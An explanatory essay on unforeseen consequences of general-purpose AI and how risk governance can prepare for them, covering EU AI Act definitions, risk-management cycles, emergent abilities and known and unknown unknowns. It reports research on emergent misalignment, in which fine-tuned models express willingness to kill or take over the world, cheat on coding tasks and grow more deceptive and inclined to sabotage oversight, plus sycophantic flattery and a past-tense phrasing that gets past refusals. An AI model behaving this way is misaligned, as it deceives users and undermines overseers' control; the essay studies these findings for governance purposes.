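# Unforeseen consequences of general-purpose AI and how governance can prepare for them

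## What counts as an unforeseen consequence of general-purpose AI

An unforeseen consequence of general-purpose AI is an effect that decision-makers had not considered when they made their decisions. General-purpose AI can do many kinds of work instead of one fixed job. The same model can summarise a contract, write computer code or answer a medical question, and other companies can build it into products its developer never planned. Because nobody settles its uses in advance, nobody can list every way it might do harm. Governments and companies nonetheless manage dangerous technologies largely by listing what could go wrong and working through the items, which leaves out any effect they had not considered.

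### General-purpose AI and AI built for one task

Lawyers and scientists define general-purpose AI in slightly different ways. *Article 3* of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks however its provider markets it, and can become part of many downstream systems or applications. The model is the trained program, and a system is the product people use, which contains the model. Legislators explained in *Recital 97*, part of the Act's preamble, that they wanted a clear distinction between the two for legal certainty. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) describes ChatGPT, for example, as a system that combines a general-purpose model, at first GPT-3.5 and later GPT-4, with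 a content filter.

"Significant generality" is a loose phrase, and the legislators added a rough test for it. The European Commission points to Recital 98, under which a model counts as general if it has at least a billion parameters (the numbers a model learns during training) and its developer trained it on a large amount of data without people labelling the examples. A model's size is at best a weak guide to how people will use it. The Act has no separate category for AI agents, which carry out tasks such as creating files or acting on the web with little human oversight, but the European Commission's service desk considers them covered by the existing definitions.

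*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of research by more than 100 experts, defines general-purpose AI as models or systems that can perform a variety of tasks and do not specialise in one function or domain. A model need not cover every subject to qualify. The report includes AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of biological molecules, because researchers can adapt models of that kind to other tasks, such as finding where a small molecule will bind to a protein.

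The two definitions mostly cover the same systems, except that the Act leaves out models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before it puts them on the market. Bengio and colleagues don't exclude these models, and they note that leading companies have internal systems more capable than anything the public can use. An accident involving one of those systems would still count, even though the system had not been released.

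Narrow AI, by contrast, performs one task or a few very similar ones, such as classifying animal species. Suppose a company sells an app that identifies snakes from photographs. A safety engineer can work out most of what could go wrong from the product description. The app might label a venomous snake harmless, or label a harmless one venomous and lead somebody to kill it. It might do badly with young snakes or in poor light. With more thought, she might add that poachers could use stored photographs of a rare species and their locations. Even a narrow system can have surprising consequences, but the list is short, and she can derive every item from one known use.

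If she tried the same with a language model, her starting point under the EU AI Act would be the "intended purpose", the use that the provider specifies in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The snake app's purpose fits in one sentence, but a language model's is close to "whatever the user asks". The consequences of an error therefore vary with the request, since a wrong insulin dose can do far more harm than a flawed sonnet. Bengio and colleagues call such settings open-ended domains, in which developers typically cannot anticipate and test every possible use.

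### Dual-purpose technology

Benefit and harm often come from the same ability. A dual-purpose technology has a useful capability that can also cause harm, by misuse or by accident. Most writers call this "dual-use", but they use the term in two different senses.

In export control, dual-use goods are those with both civil and military uses. A thermal camera, for example, can find heat leaks in a house or soldiers in the dark. In the life sciences and in writing on AI safety, "dual-use" means having both beneficial and harmful uses. Bengio and colleagues define dual-use science as research and technology that people can use for beneficial purposes, such as healthcare, but can also misuse, for example to develop biological or chemical weapons.

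These two meanings don't always cover the same uses. Fraudsters who write scam messages with a language model cause harm through a non-military use. A defence ministry that translates its maintenance manuals with the same model is putting it to military use, but this doesn't obviously hurt anyone. The distinction between benefit and harm is the relevant one for unforeseen consequences, and it should cover accidents as well as misuse. For example, an agent asked to delete some files can delete the wrong ones by mistake.

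Calling a technology dual-purpose does not help identify harms that nobody has thought of. The label describes a known harm from a known ability. For example, developers know that a model good at finding flaws in software will help attackers as well as the people who repair the flaws.

### Unintended, unforeseen and unforeseeable

People often treat "unintended" and "unforeseen" as synonyms. "Unintended" is about what people wanted, and "unforeseen" is about what they had thought of.

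An unintended consequence is an effect nobody aimed at, whether or not anyone foresaw it. Doctors who prescribe chemotherapy, for example, do not intend the patient's hair to fall out, but they know it may well happen. General-purpose AI can also have effects that people foresee but do not intend. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers tested new models and could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The developers released them with additional safeguards. If one of these models did help a novice build such a weapon, the harm would be unintended but not unforeseen, because the developers had already considered the possibility.

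An effect is unforeseen only if the people making the decision did not consider it at the time. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but researchers have shown that a user can sometimes avoid a refusal by putting the request in the past tense. The developers had probably not thought of this, or they would have trained against it. Yet anyone with access to the model could have found the gap by typing one sentence, without any new knowledge.

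An unforeseeable consequence is an effect that nobody could have identified with the knowledge available at the time. Manufacturers introduced chlorofluorocarbons as refrigerants around 1930 because the gases neither caught fire nor poisoned people. Chemists did not work out until the 1970s that chlorine from these gases destroys ozone high in the atmosphere. Even a diligent committee in 1930 probably could not have predicted ozone loss.

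A consequence is unforeseen by particular people and unforeseeable at a particular time. A fraud investigator may be familiar with a use of AI that never occurred to a developer. Timing matters most for what Bengio and colleagues call emergent capabilities, which a model picks up unexpectedly in training and which even a developer who knows every detail of the set-up would struggle to predict. Such a capability may be close to unforeseeable before training, but a week afterwards the developer can test for it, and someone who misses it then has either not looked or not looked well enough. Better searching can therefore reduce the number of unforeseen effects, but it cannot find those that are unforeseeable at the time. Protection against those has to work without anyone knowing what they will be.

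The EU AI Act uses a standard of reasonableness. It defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside the intended purpose that may result from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems". On this wording, the test is what a provider could reasonably have expected, regardless of what it actually expected. The Act's definition of systemic risk, its term for large-scale risk from the most capable general-purpose models, similarly refers to "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects". An effect that nobody could reasonably foresee therefore meets that criterion only once it has happened, although a model's reach is a separate ground in the same definition. Article 3, which sets out the Act's definitions, does not define unforeseeable effects.

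### Hazard, harm and risk

Gipiškis and colleagues define harm as a negative event or social development that brings damage or loss to people, property or the environment. The harms in the Act's definition of a serious incident range from the death of a person to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

A hazard is any event or activity that could cause harm. Gipiškis and colleagues prefer "risk source" for much the same idea, and stress that it can be technical or something people do or fail to do. The Act, Gipiškis and colleagues, and Bengio and colleagues all define risk, in almost the same words, as the combination of the probability that a harm occurs and the severity of that harm. With the snake app, poor performance at dusk is a hazard and a bite is a harm. The risk depends on how often people trust the app at dusk and how bad the bites are. People often use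 "risk" more loosely, and many published lists of AI "risks" are lists of hazards and harms by these definitions.

The definition of risk has an awkward consequence for anything missing from the list. The simplest way to combine probability and severity is to multiply them. A hazard with one chance in a thousand per year of injuring 50 people adds 0.05 expected injuries per year. An analyst with $n$ separate hazards on her list then adds up the products:

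$R_{\text{listed}} = p_1 s_1 + p_2 s_2 + \dots + p_n s_n$

If she has missed $m$ hazards, the true total has $m$ more terms, none of them negative. Omitting them has the same effect as setting each to zero, though she never judged any of them to be zero. So even if every estimate on her list is right, her total is at best correct and otherwise too low, and she can't tell from the calculation how large the error is. The sum is only a rough model, because real hazards interact and many harms are hard to quantify, but more refined arithmetic does not remove the bias.

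In red-teaming, testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Bengio and colleagues warn that finding none does not show that the risk is low, because testers often miss bugs, particularly when they have limited access or resources.

### The risk-management cycle and the missing hazard

Organisations manage risk in a cycle of identifying hazards, assessing them, reducing the risks that are too high, and monitoring what happens. Standards use different names for these steps. Bengio and colleagues count monitoring among the ways of reducing risk and put governance, the allocation of responsibility and oversight, at the centre of the cycle. Gipiškis and colleagues insist that the process should continue after a product reaches the market. The EU AI Act uses the term "post-market monitoring" for part of this work, in which providers collect and review experience from use to see whether they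 need to correct anything.

The risk management cycle can handle biological weapons as a hazard. Developers identify the hazard through threat modelling, which means mapping how someone could get from the model to the harm. They assess it by testing whether the model has the relevant knowledge and skills, then add safeguards and monitor how people use the model. Each step depends on the one before it. Developers run the test because someone has already identified the hazard, and they choose safeguards based on the results.

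A company can complete a risk assessment without detecting a hazard that nobody has identified. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which researchers gave language models further training to make them sound warm or empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or offering unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well as more reliable models on benchmarks, the standard tests of ability. If a company had made its chatbot friendlier before anyone published this result, its list of hazards would not have included friendly tone, so nobody would have written a test for it. The standard tests would have shown no problem, and engineers would have had no reason to build a safeguard. Monitoring staff would have been looking for the kinds of misuse they already knew.

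Companies' own safety rules have the same weakness. According to Bengio and colleagues, 12 companies published or updated Frontier AI Safety Frameworks in 2025. These documents describe how the companies plan to manage serious risks from their most advanced models. A key part of them is the if-then commitment, under which a developer takes a specified action if a model reaches a specified capability. Most of the frameworks concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, advanced cyber capabilities and advanced autonomous behaviour, and a minority add other fields, such as unlawful discrimination at scale. No if-then commitment applies to a danger outside the chosen fields.

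Admittedly, some measures help whatever the hazard turns out to be. A developer can intervene more easily when something unexpected happens if it first releases a model to a small group, or keeps the model on its own servers and gives users only online access. Monitoring can also turn up a complaint that fits no category and send a new hazard back to the start of the cycle. But someone has to recognise that the complaint points to a new hazard, and by then the harm may already have happened.

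The obvious way to overlook fewer risks is to make a longer list of them. Gipiškis and colleagues compiled their catalogue partly as a checklist for this purpose. They say the key challenge in identifying risks is to overlook no potential source, but they concede that absolute certainty is out of reach and that their catalogue is not exhaustive. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) bases its list on a systematic search of the academic literature. Three researchers removed duplicates from 1,781 documents, screened the rest and kept 86, from which they drew 13 categories of systemic risk and 50 contributing sources. They warn that new risks may be missing and recommend regular updates.

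The review's method also limited what it could find. Its search terms came from the wording of the EU AI Act and from earlier papers on large-scale harm, and it covered only academic work in English. It therefore could not identify a danger that no academic had yet described.

Longer lists of hazards are still useful because a hazard that one company has not foreseen may already be known to another. Lists cannot help with what Bengio and colleagues call "unknown unknowns", the hazards that nobody is considering yet, so governments and developers need other ways to prepare for those.

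## Why consequences go unforeseen

A hazard can be missing from a list because nobody knew enough to include it, or because nobody looked for it. In a 1936 paper, *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*, the sociologist Robert Merton traced unforeseen consequences to ignorance, error, a focus on immediate interests, basic values, and predictions that change what they predict. He warned readers not to assume that such consequences must be bad.

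### Merton's five sources

Ignorance is one reason consequences go unforeseen. Before 2025, for example, a company that trained a chatbot to write insecure computer code had little reason to expect that the chatbot would then recommend violence in unrelated conversations. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) notes that this effect was discovered by accident. Merton added that some ignorance is sensible, because finding things out takes time and energy that people need for other purposes. AI developers could never release a model if they first had to learn everything about it.

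Error means having a wrong belief about what will happen. Merton singled out the habit of assuming that what worked before will work again. A similar habit in AI is to test small models and assume that a much larger one will behave the same way. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI built in several sizes. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time, compared with 8% for a version with 13 billion and 80% for the version with 175 billion. The first such error is a failure of knowledge, but a developer who knows about these jumps and still doesn't test the larger model has failed to look.

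Merton's third source was the "imperious immediacy of interest", in which people want the intended result so much that they don't consider what else might follow. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that made ChatGPT flatter users and agree with them too readily, and withdrew it within days. The company wrote afterwards that some of its expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but that it had gone ahead because users liked the update in trials. OpenAI failed to follow up its testers' doubts, though it could have done so without any new science.

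Basic values can have the same effect without any self-interest. Someone who does a thing because it is right may not ask what it will lead to. Merton's example was the Protestant ethic, in which believers worked hard and lived frugally out of duty, and so built up wealth that later undermined their frugality. A researcher who believes that science should be open might similarly publish a model for anyone to download and never ask who will download it. That too is a failure to look, however honourable the motive. (Plenty of researchers do ask the question and publish anyway, which is a different matter.)

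Finally, a public prediction can change what people do. Merton pointed to Marx's forecast that workers would grow steadily poorer, which encouraged them to organise and so slowed the trend. A warning that fraudsters will use AI to imitate customers' voices could likewise turn out wrong if it leads banks to stop accepting a voice as proof of identity. A prediction can also help make itself true, as Merton discussed in a later essay. Ganguli and colleagues argue that formulas predicting steady improvement from larger models made these models a safer investment, which encouraged companies to build more of them. In such cases, forecasters may have looked carefully and been right about the world as it was before they published, but they didn't know how others would react.

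People may fail to foresee a consequence because they lack the knowledge or because they don't look for it, and these failures need different remedies. Research and testing can supply missing knowledge, but they do little when a company has reasons not to ask what its AI might do. Such a company needs outside pressure, perhaps from a regulator that requires an answer.

### Users find and combine uses

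The organisers of an arms-control conference in Switzerland invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a drug-development company, to speak about how others could misuse the kind of AI it uses to search for new medicines. To prepare the talk, the company's researchers changed its software, which normally penalised molecules for being toxic, to reward toxicity instead. According to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), the software generated 40,000 highly toxic molecules within hours. The researchers made none of them, so these were computer designs with estimated toxicity rather than weapons.

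The researchers wrote of possible misuse that "the thought had never previously struck us". They already knew enough to foresee it, because a program that can be told to avoid toxic molecules can also be told to look for them. Merton would probably have classed the case under basic values, since the researchers said they had spent decades using computers to improve human health. They also said that nobody had trained them to consider misuse. Several of their recommendations, such as discussing the problem at scientific conferences and teaching students about it, are meant to get people to think about it. The team, led by Fabio Urbina and Sean Ekins, later briefed the White House science office, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*.

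That software had a single purpose, and reversing that purpose was enough to make the software dangerous. People can put a general-purpose model to far more uses. Ganguli and colleagues describe AI Dungeon, a video game whose makers adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing. With the right inputs, players could get the game to discuss any topic, which in effect gave them access to all of GPT-3. A safety engineer working from the game's description would have listed only the hazards of a fantasy game.

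Consequences are much harder to foresee when a model can combine tools. Suppose a developer connects a model to 20 tools, such as an email account, a web browser and a calendar. She can test each tool separately with 20 tests, but there are 190 pairs and 1,140 sets of three, before she considers the order in which the model uses them. Nearly all of these combinations will be harmless, but millions of users will try combinations she had no time to test, and one of them may find a combination that causes harm.

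### Abilities that appear with size

Developers train a language model mostly to predict text, and abilities such as arithmetic develop along the way. In 2022, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, by Jason Wei and colleagues, argued that some of these abilities are emergent, meaning that smaller models lack them and larger models have them, so nobody could have predicted them by extending the smaller models' results.

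GPT-3's addition fits this definition. Ganguli and colleagues give another example from DeepMind's model Gopher. On a broad multiple-choice exam, where guessing earns 25%, versions of Gopher with fewer than 6 billion parameters all scored below 30%, but the full model, with 280 billion, scored 60%. It is hard to say how sudden the improvement was, though, because the gap in size is so wide.

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, that many jumps come from the way researchers mark the answers. Suppose a correct answer consists of ten symbols, and a model gets each symbol right with probability $p$, independently of the others. If the examiner accepts only a perfect answer, the model's expected score is

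$P(\text{all ten right}) = p^{10}$

If larger models raise $p$ steadily from 50% to 80% to 95%, the share of perfect answers rises from 0.1% to 11% to 60%. On a graph, the ability seems to appear suddenly. Giving credit for each correct symbol would show gradual improvement instead.

The reply is strong on forecasting, since it suggests that researchers can often find a smooth curve beneath the jump. It is less reassuring about practical effects, because an attacker's program either works or it doesn't, and a nearly correct one may be useless to him until a slightly better model gets it right. Researchers can also find the curve only for tasks they have thought to measure. Schaeffer and his co-authors could rescore the arithmetic tests because other researchers had already written them.

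There may be no smooth measure of harmful behaviour. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) points out that alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour fits human values and goals, lacks a continuous and well-calibrated scale. Researchers therefore have to rely on rougher scores when training changes a model's behaviour in disturbing ways that nobody intended.

### Emergent misalignment

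Companies often adapt a finished model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with an answer that contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming, a result the team named emergent misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) describes the model as expressing willingness to kill people and a wish to take over the world.

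Researchers usually have a second AI model score the answers. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) gives the scoring rule that Betley's team used. Each answer is scored from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and it counts as misaligned only if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, which excludes gibberish. In the original experiment, about 20% of answers were misaligned on eight questions the team had picked because they showed interesting behaviour. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%, which is probably the better guide.

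As controls, Betley's team also trained one model on secure code and another on insecure code that the user had openly requested, for example for a computer security class. Neither became misaligned. Insecure code alone was therefore not enough to cause the effect. It also seemed to matter that the assistant gave users the code without telling them it was insecure.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that the effect also occurs in many fields besides code. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and used GPT-4o to write correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. Training on any set of wrong answers made the model broadly misaligned, while training on the correct answers did not. One model trained on bad advice about car maintenance suggested robbing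 a bank when a user asked how to make money quickly. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, and they are also harder to notice when people review training data.

The same team got a similar result with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own answers and receives only a score for each. They rewarded o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, for wrong answers in four fields, and several of the resulting models became broadly misaligned. A score carries much less information than a written example, so these models can't simply have copied malicious behavior from text someone else wrote.

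How often this would happen in ordinary use is much less clear. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but when they trained 12 openly available models on insecure code, twice each, only two became misaligned both times and three more did so once. The two that became misaligned both times were the largest chat models in the study, with 235 and 671 billion parameters. Size cannot be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues cite work in which a model with only 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 40% of the time after training on different data.

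Mixing in ordinary data often weakens the effect. Wang and colleagues saw misalignment once 25% of the health answers were wrong, but with code it took 75%. *Activation Oracles* (2025) fine-tuned six smaller models on an equal mix of harmful advice and ordinary conversations, and only one became significantly misaligned, at a rate of 18%. The source of the text also matters. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuning models on web documents about villains and domination did not reliably produce the effect, while using artificial question-and-answer pairs with the same content did.

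Small differences in presentation can change the outcome. Li and colleagues rewrote advice as computer code, and code as advice, without altering the content, and misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. Rao and colleagues at first found that about 40 examples of good financial advice corrected a misaligned model and even protected it against further bad training. They then noticed that the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. After they made the lengths similar, they could misalign the corrected model again.

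These results suggest that the effect depends largely on particular training choices. Schreiber and Goldstein go further and call it avoidable. In their experiments, the models learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned, so a developer could stop training early. In five of the seven training runs that produced misalignment, stopping early prevented it and kept at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. But Schreiber and Goldstein found the safe stopping point by testing saved copies of each model for misalignment, which a developer in 2024 would not have known to do.

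A developer who does run the test can still miss problems. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that models with similar overall rates of misalignment can misbehave in different ways, and that a low rate can hide large shifts in particular behaviours. For example, Wang and colleagues trained a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks. It scored 0% on their main misalignment test, but further tests showed that it had become more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight.

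### Systems and people that interact

Some effects don't belong to any one model. In 2011 two booksellers on Amazon used simple pricing programs to sell the same out-of-print book about flies. The biologist Michael Eisen worked out the rules by watching the prices. One program set its price at 0.9983 times its rival's, to be slightly cheaper. The other charged 1.270589 times the first seller's price, perhaps because its owner had good reviews and planned to buy the book from the first seller if anyone ordered it. A full round of adjustments therefore multiplied the price by

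$0.9983 \times 1.270589 \approx 1.268$

At that rate, the price of a $100 book passes $23 million on the 52nd round, and the real price also exceeded $23 million before anyone intervened. Each rule made some commercial sense. The fault appeared only when the two programs responded to each other, so testing either one with an ordinary rival price would not have revealed it.

General-purpose AI adds to this problem because so many organisations use the same few models. For example, ten employers might each screen job applications with software that wrongly rejects one good candidate in ten. If the ten programs make their mistakes independently, the chance that all ten reject a particular good candidate is $0.1^{10}$, or one in ten billion. If all ten employers use the same model and it makes the same mistakes everywhere, the chance is one in ten. Testing the model would show a 10% error rate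 in both cases, so someone would have to study the job market to tell them apart.

Models can also affect each other through training. In distillation, developers train one model on the output of another, and Schreiber and Goldstein cite research showing that misalignment can spread this way. A company might then have a misaligned model even though it never used harmful training material of its own.

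People adapt as well. Employers may stop reading applications once the software seems reliable, and applicants may learn to tailor their applications to it. A developer can simulate some of this before release, but the simulated people will do only what she has thought of.

### What researchers can and cannot predict

With so many surprises, it is tempting to conclude that general-purpose AI is unpredictable by nature. Ganguli and colleagues took a more careful view in 2022. They argued that large models are predictable overall and unpredictable in detail. The predictable part is the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Researchers had found that loss falls along a simple curve, known as a scaling law, as developers use more computing power, data and parameters in the right proportions. For computing power $C$ the law has the form

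$L = aC^{-b}$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants that researchers estimate from smaller models. If $b$ is 0.05, for instance, ten times as much computing power multiplies the loss by $10^{-0.05}$, or about 0.89. The loss falls by 11% with every tenfold increase, for as long as the law holds.

Overall performance can improve smoothly while particular abilities improve suddenly, because any one task is a tiny part of everything a model does. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than the temperature on a given day. They conclude that nobody can predict a model's specific abilities ahead of time.

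This claim now looks too strong, at least for abilities that somebody has already named. OpenAI reported in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that it had predicted GPT-4's success rate on a set of programming problems before training finished, using models trained with as little as a thousandth of the computing power. It also said that some abilities remained hard to predict. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Charlie Snell and colleagues trained small models directly on a task so that the ability would appear at a smaller scale. In some cases, they could then predict whether a model trained with up to four times as much computing power would have it. This is progress, but it gives limited warning because developers have often increased computing power more than fourfold from one generation to the next.

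Researchers have also made progress in predicting emergent misalignment. Before fine-tuning a model, Li and colleagues measured how far its internal response to each test question lay from its responses to the training examples. After fine-tuning, the model gave more malicious answers to questions that were closer to the training examples. Across 12 combinations of model and training data, the rank correlation between distance and malice averaged -0.73, where -1 would be a perfect inverse ordering. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) likewise report in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could predict its alignment scores afterwards.

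The correlation of -0.73 is less impressive than it looks. Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 questions, which smooths out noise, and reported the layer of each model that gave the strongest correlation, although many other layers showed the same pattern. They had also removed questions that left little room for a malicious answer. Their method ranks questions by how badly a model will answer them, so a company would still have to suspect that its training data might cause this kind of trouble before it had a reason to run the calculation.

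Researchers also disagree about the cause, which affects how far anyone can trust such predictions in a new case. Wang and colleagues think that models learn a range of characters from their original training text, and that training on bad advice activates a nasty one. They found a pattern of internal activity that they call the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made a normal model misaligned, and weakening it made misaligned models behave better. Li and colleagues object that a model instructed to play an evil character is about as evil on distant questions as on close ones, unlike a fine-tuned model. They also took the internal direction associated with misalignment in a model trained on insecure code and removed it from a model trained on bad medical advice, which made the second model more misaligned. This evidence suggests that a single evil character is too simple an explanation, though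 characters may still be part of the cause.

All these predictions start from a behaviour that someone has already described. Wang and colleagues also tried searching without one. They set aside their misalignment questions and ranked about 2.1 million internal features only by how much more active each had become on the fine-tuning examples. The toxic persona and three features linked to sarcasm were among the top 100. An engineer who read those 100 might have noticed that something was wrong before anyone had seen the model misbehave.

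The researchers admit that theirs was an easy case. They already knew that the model misbehaved, and the fine-tuning had been brief and narrow. They did not establish whether the method could show which features cause harm without a test for that harm. An engineer who had a new model and did not suspect a problem would face the same list of 100 features, most of them probably harmless, without knowing what to look for.

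## Known unknowns and unknown unknowns

An engineer with 100 unfamiliar features and no particular suspicion may be facing an unknown unknown, a possible event that she has not identified. If a colleague tells her that fine-tuning can make a model malicious, that event becomes a known unknown. She has now identified it and can test for it, but she doesn't know how likely or how bad it is.

### The four-way table

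| Category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Known known | A fact that decision-makers have and use | Language models sometimes state falsehoods confidently |
| Known unknown | A possible event they have identified, without knowing its likelihood, timing or severity | A model helps a novice develop a biological weapon |
| Unknown known | A warning on record that they did not use | Testers' doubts about the flattering version of GPT-4o |
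| Unknown unknown | A possible event they have not identified at all | Emergent misalignment, before 2025 |

The idea of a four-part grid dates back at least to 1955, when the psychologists Joseph Luft and Harrington Ingham devised the Johari window, an exercise in which people choose adjectives to describe themselves and each other. EBSCO's *Johari Window* explains that the four panes hold what a person and others both know about that person, what only the person knows, what only others know, and what neither knows.

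By the late 1960s, American weapons engineers were dividing their technical problems into known unknowns and unknown unknowns, or "unk-unks" for short. Aviation writers later gave the example of metal fatigue, which caused crashes of the de Havilland Comet airliner in the 1950s.

Donald Rumsfeld, then the US defence secretary, made the terms famous on 12 February 2002, when a reporter asked about the lack of evidence that Iraq was supplying terrorists with weapons of mass destruction. His answer left out a fourth category, unknown knowns, which the philosopher Slavoj Žižek added in 2004 to describe things that people know but pretend not to. For risk management, it is more useful to define an unknown known more narrowly, as a recorded warning that decision-makers did not use. It may never have reached them, or they may have read it and set it aside.

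### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

The economist Frank Knight drew a related distinction much earlier, in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921). He used "risk" for chances that people can measure. A champagne maker can't tell which bottles will burst, but if about the same share bursts every year, he can treat the loss as a fixed cost. Knight used "uncertainty" for cases, including many business decisions, that are too unlike any others for people to work out such a rate.

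Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, describes how the legal scholar Julia Black connects the two vocabularies. Known knowns are risks, because people can quantify them, and known unknowns are uncertainties. Unknown unknowns are a further state, which Knight's scheme leaves out on the usual reading. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, take Knight to mean that people can list the possible events but can't give them probabilities. With the most advanced AI, they argue, nobody can even complete the list. They contrast this with medicine, where doctors may not know how often a new drug will damage the liver but do know what liver damage looks like. (Not everyone accepts this reading of Knight. Richard Langlois and Metin Coşgel argued in 1993 that he already had in mind outcomes that nobody could classify.)

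Andy Stirling, who studies science policy at the University of Sussex, asks separately how well people know what could happen and how well they know the likelihoods. He set out the four possible answers in *Keep it complex* (2010):

| | Likelihoods well understood | Likelihoods poorly understood |
|---|---|---|
| **Outcomes well understood** | Risk | Uncertainty |
| **Outcomes poorly understood or disputed** | Ambiguity | Ignorance |

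Stirling's ignorance is close to an unknown unknown, but Rumsfeld's list has nothing like ambiguity. A survey could establish fairly exactly how many teenagers confide in a chatbot, for instance, and people would still disagree about whether to count this as a harm. Better figures would not settle the matter. (Many economists use "ambiguity" for unknown probabilities, which Stirling calls uncertainty.)

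### When the list of possibilities grows

In standard decision theory, a person starts with a complete list of possibilities, gives each one a probability and adjusts the probabilities as evidence comes in, but never adds to the list. Theorists who study unawareness drop the assumption that the list is complete.

Being unaware of a hazard is different from giving it a probability of zero. Someone who is certain that a hazard won't occur can say so and bet on it. Nobody can offer that bet to an unaware person, because the offer would make them aware of the hazard. This makes unawareness hard to measure, but a single question is sometimes enough to remove it.

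Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for adding a new possibility in *"Reverse Bayesianism"* (2013). The person makes room for it by scaling down the old probabilities, and keeps the ratio between any two old possibilities $A$ and $B$ the same:

$\dfrac{P_{\text{new}}(A)}{P_{\text{new}}(B)} = \dfrac{P_{\text{old}}(A)}{P_{\text{old}}(B)}$

Suppose a security engineer notices strange traffic on her company's network. She assigns a 60% probability to a misconfigured backup, 30% to an outside attacker and 10% to a faulty sensor. Then a colleague suggests that AI agents under test might be sending each other messages, and she assigns this explanation 20%. Under the rule, the probabilities of the other three fall to 48%, 24% and 8%, so the backup is still twice as likely as the attacker.

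Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson object that a new possibility can change the relative likelihood of the old ones. In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* (2021) they imagine that you see your partner, who had said she would be working late, enter your best friend's house. You conclude that the two are having an affair and are not just warm friends. Someone then points out that they might be planning a surprise party for your birthday, which had not occurred to you. Warm friends might well plan a party, so the affair should now seem less likely relative to friendship. A company that adds a new hazard to its register may similarly have to reassess how likely the existing hazards are relative to one another, and not only lower all their probabilities by the same proportion.

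Karni and Vierø later extended their theory to people who suspect that their list is incomplete and allow for something they have not thought of. Putting a number on that possibility requires separate methods for estimating the unseen. Carpenter and colleagues include a growing list in their model of AI catastrophes, which separates events that nobody has imagined, those imagined but not seen, and those that have happened. Writing scenarios moves events out of the unimagined group.

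### Unknown to whom

Luft and Ingham's window always specifies who knows what, whereas Rumsfeld spoke only of what "we" don't know. The difference matters because other people may know what "we" don't. In *Defense Secretary Rumsfeld Press Conference, June 6* (2002), he said that he had reviewed old intelligence and found significant events that countries had missed for years, in some cases for 13 years. The people who carried out a secret weapons programme, for example, would have known about it all along.

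A hazard of general-purpose AI may be unknown to the developer, the regulator, specialists or everyone, and the remedy depends on who is unaware of it. A developer can consult specialists who know more than it does, and a regulator can require the developer to share what it knows, but neither step helps with a hazard that nobody knows about.

These cases are easy to confuse because people inside an organisation tend to say "nobody knew" when they mean that nobody in the room did. "The company knew" can also mislead if one team saw something but the people with the power to act never heard about it.

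### Chlorofluorocarbons and the ozone layer

In the 1920s, refrigerators used gases such as ammonia, sulphur dioxide and methyl chloride, and leaks could kill. In 1928, Thomas Midgley and his colleagues, working for General Motors, found a substitute among the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). At a meeting of the American Chemical Society in 1930, Midgley inhaled some of the gas and blew out a candle with it, showing that it avoided the known hazards of refrigerants, poisoning and fire.

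It was also very stable, which seemed another advantage. Because almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks CFCs down, they last long enough to drift up into the stratosphere. There, ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms, which react with ozone (O₃), the gas that absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet light:

$\text{Cl} + \text{O}_3 \rightarrow \text{ClO} + \text{O}_2$

$\text{ClO} + \text{O} \rightarrow \text{Cl} + \text{O}_2$

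The chlorine atom comes out of the second reaction unchanged, so it can go round again and destroy thousands of ozone molecules.

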